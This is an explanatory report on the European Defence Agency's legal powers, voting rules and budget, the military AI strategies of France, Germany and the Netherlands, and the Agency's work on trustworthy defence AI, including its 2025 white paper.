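# The European Defence Agency and National Defence AI Strategies

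## What the European Defence Agency can and cannot decide

The European Defence Agency is a European Union body, based in Brussels, that helps national defence ministries plan, research and buy military equipment together. EU governments set it up in July 2004. All 27 member states now take part, according to the European Union's *European Defence Agency (EDA)* page. Denmark was the last to join, in 2023, after its voters ended the country's opt-out from EU defence policy. The Agency has no troops and is intergovernmental, which means that national governments run it, decide together and keep their own powers. Several of those governments have published plans for military artificial intelligence. The Agency's ability to bring these plans closer together depends first on what its members allow it to decide.

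The European Defence Agency's tasks come from two articles of the Treaty on European Union. Article 42(3) gives its general mission, which is to identify what Europe's armed forces need, promote ways of meeting those needs, strengthen the defence industry, and help the Council (where ministers of the member states meet) judge whether capabilities are improving. Article 45 lists its specific tasks. The Agency helps set capability objectives and evaluates whether states keep their commitments. It also helps harmonise military requirements and purchasing methods, proposes joint projects, manages some of them, and supports defence research and industry. Evaluation is the task closest to supervision, but the member states agree the criteria themselves and face no penalty for a bad result.

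In 2024, ministers revised the Agency's list of core tasks, expanding it from three to five and giving more weight to joint purchasing and innovation, according to the European Defence Agency's *EDA steps up as intergovernmental nexus of defence at EU level*.

Kaja Kallas, the EU's High Representative for Foreign Affairs and Security Policy, is Head of the European Defence Agency. André Denk, a German lieutenant general, runs it from day to day as Chief Executive. The Steering Board makes the decisions, and each member state has one representative on it with authority to commit its government. Defence ministers should meet there at least twice a year, and at other times their armaments, capability or research directors can sit in their place. The agency's *EDA and EU Military Committee deepen cooperation as Agency's role expands* (2026) describes it as "funded and directed by Ministries of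 Defence".

### How a proposal becomes a decision

The Council of the EU's *Council Decision (CFSP) 2015/1835* (2015), which serves as the Agency's statute, sets out the voting rules. These would apply, for example, to a hypothetical proposal that the Agency spend next year drafting a common test method for military AI.

The proposal must first fit the guidelines that the Council unanimously adopts for the Agency. It then goes to the Steering Board, which by default decides by qualified majority. Votes are weighted as in the Council, so a decision ordinarily needs at least 55 per cent of the states (15 of the 27), representing at least 65 per cent of the EU's population. The European Commission, the EU's executive, has a seat on the board but no vote. Under the default rule alone, most ministries could overrule a few.

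Under Article 9(3), no vote takes place if any state's representative declares that it intends to oppose a decision "for important and stated reasons of national policy". The objecting state can then take the matter to the Council and ask for guidelines, or the Steering Board can refer it to the Council by qualified majority. In either case the Council acts by unanimity, so the objecting state can block a decision there too. The state only has to give its reasons, and nobody is responsible for judging whether they are important enough.

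If no state objects and the test method is approved, that approval directs the work of the Agency's staff. It doesn't oblige any ministry to use the method, because Articles 2 and 5 of the Decision leave the member states' powers in defence matters unchanged. A government could vote for the common method and still test its own systems another way.

The Steering Board must adopt the general budget unanimously. This budget pays for staff, meetings, studies and activities that benefit every member. The Head of the Agency sends the board a first estimate by 31 March, a revised one by 30 June and a full draft by 30 September, and the board has until 31 December to adopt it. Each state pays in proportion to its gross national income, so Germany pays far more than Malta, but either state can block the budget.

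If a year begins without a budget, the Agency may spend at most one twelfth of the previous year's budget each month. Based on the budget first adopted for 2026, the limit would be about €5.7 million a month. The board can relax the monthly limit by qualified majority, but the year's total can't exceed the previous year's. A single government can therefore keep the Agency from growing without being able to close it.

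### Projects that some states pay for

Most of the practical work happens in ad hoc projects, which the participating states fund outside the general budget. The Decision provides for two kinds.

The Steering Board has to approve a Category A project. All member states are presumed to join and "in principle" contribute, but a state can opt out by telling the Chief Executive. For a Category B project, one or more states announce that they intend to set it up, others may ask to opt in, and the initiators decide whom to admit. It automatically becomes an Agency project unless the Steering Board decides otherwise within a month.

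In a hypothetical example of the second route, five ministries put up €20 million for software that picks out vehicles in drone video. State A pays €8 million, B €5 million, C €3 million, and D and E €2 million each.

States A and B inform the Steering Board of the plan, the budget and their reason for using the Agency. All 27 ministries receive this information. Ministries that oppose the project have a month to win a vote against it, but under a literal reading of Article 9(3), state A could prevent that vote by citing its own national policy.

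From then on, the five states make the decisions. The Decision does not set a voting rule or a formula for sharing the cost, so they have to agree on both. They might give each state one vote even though A pays four times as much as E. The other 22 states have no say in running the project and pay nothing into the €20 million. They help pay for the Agency's permanent staff, but the project's budget should cover the extra costs it directly causes. With the Steering Board's authorisation, the Agency can collect the five contributions in advance and sign the contract with a company. If the Commission added EU money, it would also take part in the decisions.

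The Decision has no rule on who owns the software, so the five states must settle this in their project arrangement and in the contract. For example, the company could keep the code and license it to each of the five for its own armed forces. If a sixth state asks to join later, the five have two months to decide whether to let it in. That state has no automatic claim on the results.

None of them has to buy the finished product. E can leave its licence unused. A can order a rival system from a national supplier even after paying €8 million for the development, because nothing in the Decision prevents it. This matters a good deal for AI, where much work remains after a successful demonstration before several armies can run the software on their own networks and data.

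Real groups are often about this size. In November 2026 the European Defence Agency's *Info hub* announced that six member states planned to buy equipment or services for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear surveillance jointly through the Agency. For 2025 the European Defence Agency (2026) counted 87 ad hoc projects in research and capability development, worth €558 million. The 2024 accounts on the Agency's budget page give a better idea of annual spending, with €270.5 million spent on ad hoc projects and €49.4 million from the general budget. How much the Agency does in AI therefore depends heavily on which ministries choose to pay for particular projects.

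### What EU law leaves to the states

The limits on the Agency reflect a broader limit on the EU's powers. Under Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union, national security "remains the sole responsibility of each Member State". The EU can support defence cooperation, but this article gives governments strong grounds to resist any EU body that tries to direct their forces.

Article 346 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union lets a state take the measures it considers necessary to protect its essential security interests in the production of and trade in arms, munitions and war material. The state may also withhold information if disclosure would harm those interests. A ministry can rely on this article to give a contract for targeting software to a national company without the usual EU-wide competition. The EU's Court of Justice reads the exception narrowly and expects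 the state to show why it needs the measure, so ordinary office software for a defence ministry would be unlikely to qualify. The measure must also not distort competition in products without a specifically military purpose.

A third, more specific reservation applies to AI. The AI Act of 2024 is the EU's general law on artificial intelligence and sets binding duties for high-risk systems. Article 2(3) excludes AI systems marketed or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether by a public authority or a private company.

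Because of the word "exclusively", the drone-video software in the example falls outside the Act only as long as nobody but armed forces uses it. If a border police force adopts it, the Act applies to that use, and the force must ensure that the system complies. A company that sells one product to both armies and police has to meet the Act's requirements from the start. Many AI systems have civilian origins, so the question of whether a system's use is exclusively military will come up often.

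Where the exemption applies, no general EU law on AI governs what a ministry builds or fields. International humanitarian law, national law and any rules the ministry sets for itself still apply. The Agency can offer advice, as one of its working groups did in the TAID white paper of May 2025, but it cannot make that advice binding.

### The Commission and NATO

The Commission, which readers of the news easily confuse with the Agency, has much more money for defence. It runs the European Defence Fund, the EU programme for joint defence research and development. The fund's budget for 2021–2027 is €7.3 billion, according to the European Office of Cyprus' *Commission mobilises €910 million to boost European defence and close capability gaps*. In April 2026 the Commission chose 57 projects for just over €1 billion, with €675 million for developing capabilities and €332 million for research, according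 to European Pravda's *EU to invest over €1 billion in 57 defence projects* (2026). That round is worth nearly 13 times the Agency's general budget for 2027.

Some of the European Defence Fund's money goes to AI. The European Commission's *Commission continues to strengthen European collaborative defence research and development* (2025) includes a technological challenge on AI for tactical situational awareness, a unit's understanding of what is happening around it. The Agency's advantage is its direct contact with the ministries that will use the equipment. Its work overlaps with the Commission's, and in 2025 it supported 42 Fund initiatives with a combined value of more than €300 million.

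NATO is a separate military alliance of 32 countries, including 23 of the EU's 27 members. It has a command structure, plans for collective defence and sets capability targets for its allies. The Agency has no command structure and does not plan for collective defence, but its capability priorities are meant for the same national forces that NATO relies on. The Decision therefore calls for transparency between the Agency and NATO, and the Steering Board may invite NATO's Secretary-General to its meetings.

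### Budget and staff

The Agency is small but growing fast, with its general budget rising by about 38 per cent from 2025 to 2027. The 2025 budget was €56.7 million after three amendments, and in December 2025 the Steering Board adopted a budget of €68.6 million for 2026. On 17 November 2026 ministers agreed on €78 million for 2027. Nordic Defence Sector's *EU agrees on eight areas for defence cooperation* (2026) puts this at 8.7 per cent above 2026, which implies that the 2026 budget had by then risen to about €71.8 million.

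Little of this money is available for projects. The 2026 budget, as first adopted, included €46.8 million for running the Agency and €12.2 million for its operational work, with the remaining €9.6 million listed as "other".

Staff numbers have also risen. Gessant's *European Defence Agency aims to have complete picture of its strengthening*, published by Agence Europe, gives Denk's figures of 235 people in December 2025 and 50 more by the end of 2026. Of the extra posts, 19 came from the expansion that ministers endorsed in May 2026, and the rest from decisions made in 2025.

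These sums are tiny compared with what the member states spend themselves. Their combined defence expenditure was €418 billion in 2025 and is projected to reach €454 billion in 2026, according to the newest defence data in the July 2026 issue of the European Defence Agency's *European Defence Matters* (2026). The states' defence spending in 2025 was roughly 7,400 times the Agency's general budget, and their spending on research and development, at €17 billion, was about 300 times that budget. The Agency can't buy influence over national AI programmes with so little money, so it has to persuade ministries that working together will save them money or get them something better.

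### The strengthening of 2025 and 2026

In October 2025 the European Council, where the EU's heads of state and government meet, called for a stronger Agency. On 1 December defence ministers considered a plan with five lines of action, which the European Defence Agency's *EU Member States consider expanding EDA's role in defence cooperation* sets out:

- more research, technology and innovation, through a larger Hub for European Defence Innovation (the Agency's unit for testing new technology with soldiers)
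- a more central role in capability development, with closer monitoring through CARD, the review that compares national defence plans, and an annual readiness report
- joint purchasing of military services and off-the-shelf equipment
- internal reorganisation and more resources
- partnerships with Ukraine, NATO and others.

Ministers also discussed the more ambitious idea of making the Agency the primary decision-making body for capability development at EU level. Kallas also wanted an Agency able to "lead, not just facilitate", as The Brussels Times reported from the Agency's annual conference in *Kallas calls for European Defence Agency leadership in EU defence* (2026).

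On 12 May 2026, ministers endorsed a more modest plan. They agreed to expand the Agency in three steps over three years and approved the first, for 2026, which concentrates on innovation, experiments with new equipment, and purchasing. The European Defence Agency's announcement does not mention a primary decision-making body. In it, the Agency promises a procurement centre able to run several purchases at once, but only for contracted services and equipment already on the market. A new AI system that still needs years of development would fall outside that remit. Denk said that under this outcome member states "remain firmly in the driving seat".

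The later steps, for 2027 and 2028, were due to go to ministers in September. The Council of the EU's *Foreign Affairs Council (Defence)* (2026) page listed a Steering Board meeting for 28 September 2026, chaired by Kallas, and that day's entry in the European Defence Agency's *Latest news* reports that member states had approved the strengthening. Two days later ministers had the first annual readiness report, one of the plan's monitoring tools.

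The September approval could not by itself have changed the voting rules or given the Agency power over a ministry. The Steering Board can amend the Agency's financial provisions and staff regulations, but only the Council can rewrite its 2015 Decision, which sets the voting rules. As of March 2026, the EU's official copy of the Decision showed a correction but no amendments. The public versions of the plan from December, May and July dealt with people, money and new functions, and did not propose a new voting rule or a binding power.

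Removing the right to stop a vote would take a new Council decision. Under Article 45 of the Treaty, the Council can adopt one by qualified majority, a lower threshold than the unanimity required for the Agency's annual budget.

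## The defence AI strategies of France, Germany and the Netherlands

No EU body can direct the military AI programmes of France, Germany and the Netherlands, so each country's defence ministry has written its own plan. France published its plan first, in 2019, and has since given military AI the most money and central authority. The Netherlands followed in 2023. Germany has the largest economy of the three but had no defence-wide AI document until April 2026.

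### France

The French plans go back to "L'intelligence artificielle au service de la défense", the report that the defence ministry's AI Task Force published in September 2019. It lists seven priority areas:

- decision support for planning and running operations
- intelligence
- collaborative combat, in which aircraft, vehicles and ships share data automatically
- robotics
- operations in cyberspace
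- logistics and maintenance
- administration and health.

The ministry planned to spend about €100 million a year on AI from 2019 to 2025 and to have around 200 AI specialists by 2023. It created a coordination cell of about ten people inside its Defence Innovation Agency, and a defence ethics committee to advise the minister. The cell could track projects across the armed forces but was too small to build much itself.

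In April 2021, the ethics committee published an opinion advising the minister that France should give up fully autonomous lethal weapons. It defined these as systems that can change their own rules of operation and attack without a human commander assessing the situation. It accepted lethal weapons with some autonomous functions, provided that a commander assigns the task and limits it in time, space and type of target. A drone that finds and strikes a tank within an area and time window set by a commander could therefore be acceptable. The opinion excludes very little that an army would want to buy, since few commanders would want a weapon that can change its own rules of operation.

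A second phase began in March 2024 with a new ministerial strategy. The military planning law for 2024–2030 sets aside €2 billion for defence AI, or about €286 million a year, nearly three times the 2019 plan. In the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of parliament, the sponsors of an amendment objected that this sum has to cover everything from intelligence and cybersecurity to maintenance and imagery. They wanted €500 million of it reserved for AI that helps commanders, because they feared this work would lose out to uses where industry already has products to sell.

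The ministry gave the work to a new body, the Agence ministérielle pour l'intelligence artificielle de défense (AMIAD), which began operating on 1 May 2024. According to the Ministère des Armées' *Sommet pour l'action sur l'IA*, AMIAD supervises and coordinates all the ministry's AI projects and reports directly to the minister. Its engineers work at Bruz, in Brittany, and its researchers at Palaiseau, near Paris. A slide in AMIAD's *Défense et IA* (2024) summarises the agency's mission as putting AI into production, which is broadly what the 2019 cell could not do.

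AMIAD had about 100 staff and a budget of €300 million when it opened its research centre, according to ActuIA's *AMIAD inaugurates its research hub and signs partnership with Mistral AI*. That budget is close to one year's share of the €2 billion. The ministry wanted 300 people there by the end of 2026.

The ministry ordered a supercomputer for classified work and installed it at Suresnes, outside Paris. AMIAD's director, Bertrand Rondepierre, told members of the Assemblée nationale in January 2025 that its name, Asgard, is an acronym that begins with the French for "sovereign architecture". The French telecoms company Orange and the American firm Hewlett Packard Enterprise won the contract together, beating the French computer maker Atos. Sovereignty here means that France owns the machine and controls access to it, though the hardware can come from abroad.

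The ministry has turned mainly to French companies for software. AMIAD signed a memorandum of understanding with Mistral AI, France's best-known developer of language models, and in January 2026 the ministry announced a framework agreement that gives all the armed forces access to Mistral's models. Oxford Analytica, a British analysis firm, also points to Comand AI, a French start-up whose Prevail software helps staff officers make decisions faster. In February 2026, AMIAD agreed to set up a joint laboratory with the engineering school ENSTA for research on drones and robots (Theatrum Belli, *Création d'un laboratoire dédié à l'IA et de la robotique*, 2026).

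The biggest change for suppliers came on 19 June 2026, when the armed forces minister, Catherine Vautrin, declared defence AI an essential security interest of France. According to the Ministère des Armées press release *L'IA de défense désignée comme intérêt essentiel de sécurité pour la nation* (2026), ordinary public purchasing rarely combines speed, access to the best technology and trusted suppliers. The new status lets France use exceptional procedures allowed under EU law, and Vautrin expects some purchases to take weeks instead of months. She put AI on the same level as nuclear deterrence, intelligence and cryptography.

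The wording matches the exception in Article 346. The ministry defines defence AI as AI built into systems that allow the use or suppression of force, but Vautrin also promised benefits for cybersecurity, intelligence and the preparation of forces. A language model that summarises reports for a headquarters would fit that definition poorly, and if the ministry bought one without competition, a rival supplier from another EU state might have grounds for a legal challenge. AMIAD is responsible for turning the decision into working procedures.

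The announcement mentions Europe only as the source of the law that permits the exception. It doesn't mention the Agency or joint purchases with other states.

### Germany

Before 2026, German policy on military AI was spread across several documents. The federal government's AI strategy of November 2018, updated in December 2020, dealt mainly with research and the civilian economy and left defence to the defence ministry. In 2019 the Army's development office wrote a paper on AI in land forces, which represented only the Army's position. It covered swarms of small drones for reconnaissance and attack, and better use of data in maintenance and personnel work. The ministry later added a data strategy and digitalisation plans that covered AI as one technology among many.

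Stenglin, a journalist at the German news service Table.Media, pointed out that the Bundeswehr, the German armed forces, had decided to buy loitering munitions (drones that circle over an area and then dive onto a target) while it still lacked an AI strategy. The ministry had by then announced that a concept would follow in the autumn. *Mehr KI für Verteidigung und Resilienz*, published by the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, a foundation close to the governing Christian Democrats, argues for clear responsibilities so that fear of mistakes does not paralyse decisions.

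*Künstliche Intelligenz* (2026), numbered K-9000/102, is the German defence ministry's (BMVg) AI concept for the whole ministry and the Bundeswehr. It took effect on 9 April 2026, and a public version was online by August. The ministry calls it a "conceptual document", but in substance it is Germany's defence AI strategy, covering aims, rules of use, infrastructure and training. It aims to strengthen the forces on a digitalised battlefield, handle data more efficiently and spread the ability to use AI throughout the organisation.

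The German strategy is much weaker on funding. Shared AI systems should draw mostly on the existing Analytics & Simulation budget programme, for which the BMVg gives no figure in the strategy. If managing AI risks requires new posts, such as "AI Risk Officers", the ministry expects them to come out of existing resources. Germany has written detailed rules for AI projects but leaves each project to find its own funding, whereas France announced a sum first and then built an organisation to spend it.

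Germany also has no direct equivalent of AMIAD. The ministry's innovation and cyber department, under Lieutenant General Michael Vetter, approved the concept. The Cyber and Information Domain Service, a branch of the Bundeswehr alongside the Army, Navy and Air Force, coordinates AI projects and leads the construction of common infrastructure. BWI, the state-owned company that runs the Bundeswehr's IT, will operate the central platform on a private cloud. The Bundeswehr Cyber Innovation Hub, founded in 2017, tries out start-ups' digital products with soldiers but has no authority over the ministry's other AI projects. Oxford Analytica therefore overstates the hub's role by treating it as AMIAD's German counterpart.

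The central part of the infrastructure stores models and provides the computing power to develop and test them. The other part, in vehicles, ships, aircraft and soldiers' equipment, runs the models and sends back data to improve them. Soldiers also need procedures for when the AI or the network fails, and in critical areas the ministry requires them to keep practising without AI.

#### Testing and human control

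The concept sets specific requirements for testing. People who had no direct part in developing a system must validate it, using data that the developers did not use for training. High-risk systems must pass "zero-failure" tests as a minimum, and any retraining requires new validation. Risk managers must also weigh the danger of not using AI, such as falling behind an enemy or losing capabilities for lack of staff. Project teams can therefore make a reasonable case for going ahead with an imperfect system.

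The German defence ministry (BMVg) wants people to keep control of critical decisions, with AI as a supporting tool. It distinguishes this control from human interaction, meaning that people take part in selecting and attacking targets. It wants such interaction whenever possible but does not require it for every use of a weapon. Less human involvement may be enough in air combat or at sea, far from civilians, than in a city. A ship's defences could therefore fire at incoming missiles without a sailor approving each shot, as long as people had set the conditions beforehand.

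Germany supports international efforts to regulate or outlaw lethal autonomous weapons. The ministry's definition of them, agreed with the Foreign Office, covers only weapons that are designed primarily to use lethal force against people alone and that perceive, decide, act and learn without any human influence. It excludes an autonomous drone built to destroy tanks and an anti-personnel weapon that doesn't learn. Like the French committee, the ministry defines the forbidden category so narrowly that most foreseeable weapons fall under the rules on human control instead.

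#### Suppliers and partners

The ministry wants to run AI systems free of unwanted outside influence and develop them further with its own data, so it tells its buyers to avoid closed, proprietary software where possible and to give weight to open standards and open-source products. It also considers cost, quick availability and secure operation when choosing foundation models, the large general-purpose models that developers adapt to particular tasks. The ministry had already asked for advice on the subject, and in February 2026 it received *KI-Souveränität der Bundesrepublik Deutschland* (2026), a study of the country's AI sovereignty by the Bundeswehr universities in Hamburg and Munich, with contributions from two Fraunhofer research institutes and BWI.

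German companies are prominent in current programmes. Helsing, a Munich company founded in 2021, is working with Sweden's Saab on AI for the electronic-warfare version of the Eurofighter jet. Helsing raised €600 million in June 2025 at a valuation of €12 billion. Oxford Analytica reports that it later partnered with the German robot maker ARX Robotics to develop an AI system for reconnaissance and strikes.

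Another programme, Uranos, is meant to give the German brigade in Lithuania a shared picture of its surroundings by combining data from drones, ground sensors, cameras and radar. The Bundestag approved the purchase in December 2025, according to Xpert.Digital, a German business website, and two combat battalions should have a first working version between 2026 and 2028. The Bundeswehr is awarding the contract to two suppliers, which should make it less dependent on a single company.

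Germany looks first to NATO for international standards. It follows the alliance's principles for responsible use of AI and intends to adopt NATO's assessment toolkit if trials go well. It also wants a common framework of standards in NATO and the EU, and would add national requirements only where law or politics makes them unavoidable. It wants EU states to apply the AI Act's military exemption in the same way. The Agency could help with these commitments, but the concept's section on international cooperation doesn't list it among the forums where Germany works on military AI.

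### The Netherlands

The Dutch Ministry of Defence published its *Defensie Strategie Data Science en AI 2023-2027* in May 2023 and sent it to parliament on 8 June. The strategy covers only four years because the ministry considers the technology too fast-moving for a longer plan. A more detailed roadmap sets the milestones. The ministry updates it continually and did not publish it with the strategy.

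The ministry asked its services what they wanted from AI and found five areas where their ambitions overlapped, which each service can pursue at its own speed. The first is unmanned autonomous systems, for instance to carry supplies or wounded soldiers over the last dangerous stretch to or from the front. The second, decision support and intelligence, includes sorting the sensor data from F-35 jets and Reaper drones. The others are logistics and predictive maintenance, business operations, and safety, where analysts would look for patterns in reports of accidents and misconduct.

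To support all five, the ministry set four objectives: data governance, better information technology, investment in skills, and working methods that make more use of data. By its own account, nobody had decided who owned some of the data or who was responsible for its quality. Units relied on local platforms because they lacked suitable central computing. The ministry struggled to find senior specialists to guide its younger recruits, and experiments often failed to reach daily use, partly because procurement rules made it hard to scale them up. In 2026, France responded to the same complaint about procurement by invoking its essential security interests, while the Dutch ministry promised to look for ways to speed up innovation.

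Most of the measures deal with these weaknesses. The ministry planned an analysis platform, a system for verifying and accrediting AI, standards for auditing algorithms, and research into countering an enemy's AI. In the covering letter, the Dutch Ministry of Defence's *Brief van de minister en staatssecretaris van Defensie* (2023), ministers reported that work had begun on a highly classified network for sharing data and on oversight of algorithms. The ministry was also funding a data science centre with its own professor at the Netherlands Defence Academy. The strategy has no total budget or recruitment target, so parliament can check whether the ministry carried out these measures but not whether it spent enough on them.

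Under the strategy, people remain responsible for setting a mission's goals and the legal and ethical limits within which a machine works. The ministry sees a growing need for defensive systems such as Patriot and Goalkeeper, which can recognise and track incoming threats faster than a person could. It supports an international ban on autonomous weapons that cannot be used in line with international law, and regulation of other weapons with autonomous features. The proposed ban depends on whether a weapon can be used lawfully, so it could cover an unpredictable anti-tank drone that the German definition leaves out. It also requires someone to judge each weapon, and governments can disagree about the result.

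#### The REAIM summits

The Netherlands has had more influence on international discussion than its size would suggest. On 15 and 16 February 2023, it co-hosted the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) with South Korea in The Hague. Governments, companies and researchers attended, and the Dutch ministry wanted to use the resulting network for further policy work. The second summit was in Seoul in September 2024 and the third in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026.

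The REAIM summits produce political declarations with no legal force, and support for them has weakened. Around 60 countries endorsed the document from Seoul. In A Coruña, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed, and the United States and China did not. The German ministry nonetheless lists REAIM among the initiatives in which it helps to shape standards.

#### Suppliers and later plans

The Dutch defence ministry accepts that it can't do everything itself, so it follows civilian technology where possible and tries to influence civilian standards where it can't develop its own. It pays for development, alone or with strategic partners, when the market is too slow or when it needs full control over how a system works. Its contracts must let it export all its data, so that no supplier can lock it in. For research it relies on three Dutch institutes, TNO (applied science), NLR (aerospace)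 and MARIN (maritime), and it agreed in November 2026 to strengthen its cooperation with them, according to NLR's *Balanced use of artificial intelligence*.

Some of its partners want stricter national control. The defence working group of the Netherlands AI Coalition, a network of companies, public bodies and researchers, argues that knowledge of how vital defence AI works has to stay in the country. For less sensitive uses, it is willing to borrow from health care or transport.

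The strategy lists the European Defence Fund and PESCO, a framework in which groups of EU states commit to joint military projects, as ways to work with others on AI. It doesn't mention the Agency, which helps run PESCO's secretariat. It names Germany and the United States as direct partners. Since 2021 the Netherlands has also belonged to the AI Partnership for Defense, a US-led group of like-minded countries.

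The Dutch Ministry of Defence's *Defence Strategy for Industry and Innovation 2025-2029* (2025) gives industry a larger role. In it, the ministry promised to invest more in innovation and help companies expand production in five national focus areas, including intelligent systems. The plan covers much more than AI and does not replace the 2023 strategy, which is due for an update in 2027 under its four-year cycle.

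### Other states and a comparison

These three countries are not representative of the whole Union. In 2023, Spain's defence ministry approved a strategy for developing and using AI. Poland's ministry has a strategy that extends to 2039, far beyond the four years that the Dutch consider the limit. In 2025 it also opened a centre for putting AI into use within its cyber forces. Italy's defence staff covered AI in a broader 2022 paper on emerging and disruptive technologies.

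| | France | Germany | Netherlands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main texts | Task Force report (2019), ministerial strategy (2024) | AI concept K-9000/102 (2026) | Data Science and AI strategy (2023) |
| Money | €2 billion for 2024–2030 | Existing budget programme, no sum given | No total given |
| Staff | Target of 300 at AMIAD by end of 2026 | New risk roles from existing resources | More senior specialists, no number |
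| Who carries it out | AMIAD, reporting to the minister | Innovation and cyber department, with the cyber service coordinating | Ministry sets the framework, services set their own pace |
| First uses | Seven areas, including intelligence, robotics and maintenance | No short list in the concept; purchases include reconnaissance and loitering munitions | Five areas, including autonomous systems, intelligence and maintenance |
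| Human control | Ethics committee rejects full autonomy, accepts limited autonomy under command | Control required, direct involvement depends on the situation | People set goals and limits; ban on weapons that cannot comply with international law |
| Suppliers and developers | Mistral AI, Orange with Hewlett Packard Enterprise | Helsing, BWI | TNO, NLR, MARIN and commercial firms |
| EU and the Agency | 2026 decision relies on an exception in EU law; no mention of the Agency | Seeks common NATO and EU standards; Agency absent from the section on cooperation | Names the European Defence Fund and PESCO, not the Agency |

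## The Agency's work on military AI

The Agency had a plan for military AI before the Dutch and German ministries did. It finalised its Artificial Intelligence in Defence Action Plan at the end of 2020, according to the European Defence Agency's *Annual Report 2020*. The plan aimed to find ways for member states to develop military AI together. The Agency pursues this aim by offering ministries support such as common terms, advice on testing, comparisons of national plans, research projects and a way to share data. Most of these require little more from a ministry than an expert's time. Joint projects also require money, and data sharing requires information that armed forces prefer to keep to themselves.

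### The Action Plan and a common vocabulary

The Agency intended to add a Strategic Research Agenda on AI to the plan, as a basis for future ad hoc projects. It launched several AI projects in the same year. One, CRAI, uses AI to help radios and radars keep working under electronic attack. Another, ATENA, which the Agency runs with the European Space Agency, is about navigating unknown surroundings by the shape of the terrain.

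The Action Plan has since expanded. *Europe's Defence Data Space*, published by the Bulgarian law firm NetLaw, lists the plan's main elements as a taxonomy (an agreed set of categories and terms), a data space, standards, testing frameworks, and requirements for ethics and trustworthiness. In 2025 the Agency's working group on trustworthy AI expected its recommendations to contribute to a "proposed" version 2.0 of the plan. The Agency's annual report for that year still refers to the Action Plan without a version number.

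The Agency was already developing its AI taxonomy in 2020, and AI now has a chapter in the technology taxonomy that accompanies its long-term research agenda. The AI taxonomy requires less of ministries than the Agency's other AI work, since they only have to use the same terms. If one ministry counts a fixed set of targeting rules as AI and another doesn't, comparing their AI programmes is of little use.

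The working group found that this chapter contributed little on trustworthiness. It proposed starting from the EU AI Act's definition of AI, which excludes software that only follows rules written by people, and adding terms for war. In the civil standard, an "AI subject" is someone whom a system affects. The group divides subjects into allied, neutral and opponent. This division is still rough because it describes opponents as people who design hostile AI systems rather than people affected by one.

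### The white paper on trustworthy AI

The TAID white paper is the most detailed product of the Action Plan. Volunteers from industry, universities and a few ministries wrote it, meeting online and in Brussels, and finished a first draft on 11 October 2024. The ministries approved the paper on 9 December, according to a university catalogue that lists it as *White Paper Trustworthiness For AI in Defence* by Costa Giraldo, De Jonge and colleagues. The Agency published it on 9 May 2025.

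The approval created no commitments. In the introduction to the European Defence Agency's *Trustworthiness for AI in Defence* (2025), the group describes its approach as "food for thought" and makes clear that the recommendations place no obligation on member states.

The paper lists 32 authors and contributors. Three of them work for ministries, two in Italy and one in Romania, and about two-thirds work for companies. None comes from the French, German or Dutch defence ministry. Those countries are represented by firms such as Thales, MBDA and Rheinmetall, and by research bodies such as the German aerospace centre DLR and the Dutch institute TNO. The three ministries had a chance to object before the paper came out. The companies that helped write it have an interest in test methods that their products can pass.

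#### What to check

The group wants ministries to judge an AI system by the risks it adds to the weapon, vehicle or headquarters that uses it, and it lists 45 properties for this purpose.

Some properties concern the data. Completeness is the degree to which a data set covers the conditions in which the system will operate, so a set of summer photographs is incomplete if the army will also fly its drones over snow. Other properties concern the trained model. Generalisation is the ability to give accurate outputs for inputs that were not in its training data. Reproducibility means that repeating the same process with the same data gives the same or similar results. Controllability, which includes meaningful human control, means that a person can intervene in how the system works.

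Some of the definitions are not ready to be used in a contract. The group defines robustness as maintaining performance "under any circumstances", which no finite set of tests can establish. For sovereignty, it asks whether a technology supports "proper sovereignty" for member states "and/or" the EU. A French model on a French-owned computer would meet the national part of that test for France, but a ministry elsewhere that had to rent the same model might conclude otherwise.

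The group is wary of treating the human operator as the safeguard for everything. Designers often rely on a person to take over when the technology fails, but the group points out that this person may be tired, bored or overloaded, or may have lost track of what the system is doing. A rule that a human must stay in control is of limited use under these conditions, and the group wants ministries to model them before settling on procedures.

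#### How to develop and test it

The group borrows its development process, the W-shaped lifecycle, from civil aviation. Engineers often draw an ordinary project as a V, with the left side running down from requirements to detailed design and the right side running up through a series of tests. An AI project has two of these Vs side by side, which form a W.

In the first half of the W, developers work on their own computers. They define the conditions of use, prepare the data, train the model and test it. In the second half, they move the model to the hardware inside the drone or vehicle and test it again there.

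Suppose the drone-video software in the earlier example finds 95 of every 100 vehicles on a large computing cluster. The drone's chip is much smaller, so the engineers shrink the model by removing some of its connections and storing its numbers less precisely, after which it finds 88. A ministry that tested the software only on the cluster would base its purchase on the wrong figure. The group also wants developers to test the model together with the steps that prepare its input and process its output, since a fault in resizing the images could spoil a good model's results.

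An army at war may not have time to go through the whole W. In the group's example, an enemy covers its anti-aircraft missile batteries with vegetation overnight. The model on board a fighter aircraft has learned to treat vegetation as background, so it stops detecting the batteries. Developers have to retrain the model before the next mission.

The group proposes incremental qualification, in which the authorities approve a small update without repeating every stage of the original process. It admits that new ways of doing this "need to be invented" and will involve a trade-off between safety and the aims of the mission. The German ministry will face the same difficulty, because its AI concept requires new validation after any retraining.

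Runtime assurance, which means checking a system while it is in use as well as testing it beforehand, could help. For instance, a monitor might detect that incoming images no longer resemble the training data and warn the pilot not to rely on the model. The group expects armed forces to depend more on such checks in future and recommends that they manage the change deliberately.

#### The recommendations

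Four of the paper's 14 recommendations are for resources that ministries could share: a European repository of AI risks in defence, a risk management framework, a standard way to evaluate general-purpose AI in military uses, and testing facilities. Three others concern updating the taxonomy, planning standards and managing incremental changes. The remaining seven cover sovereignty, runtime assurance, data governance (including ways to work with less data), AI in embedded systems, military use cases, mixed teams of specialists, and human factors and ethics.

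The Agency has since worked on some of these subjects. It has written a blueprint for sharing defence data, planned a study of generative AI and, in 2025, begun carrying out a ten-year testing strategy. The white paper should not get credit for all of this, because the Agency presents the blueprint as part of its general AI work and ministries had wanted better testing for years. Creating the risk repository would be a stronger sign that ministries had taken the advice seriously, because they would probably have to tell each other about failures in their own systems.

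### Comparing national plans

CARD is more demanding for ministries than the white paper because they have to tell the Agency what they intend to spend and develop. Each cycle takes two years, despite the word "annual" in its name. Agency staff hold talks with each ministry, then look for points where several national plans converge and turn the most promising into "collaborative opportunities".

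In the 2024 cycle they judged these by urgency, relevance to EU and NATO priorities, effect on European industry, and maturity. Those on the final list had attracted the most interest and already shown some progress, according to the European Defence Agency (2024). CARD is therefore better suited to finding what ministries already want to do together than to promoting an idea that few of them have thought of.

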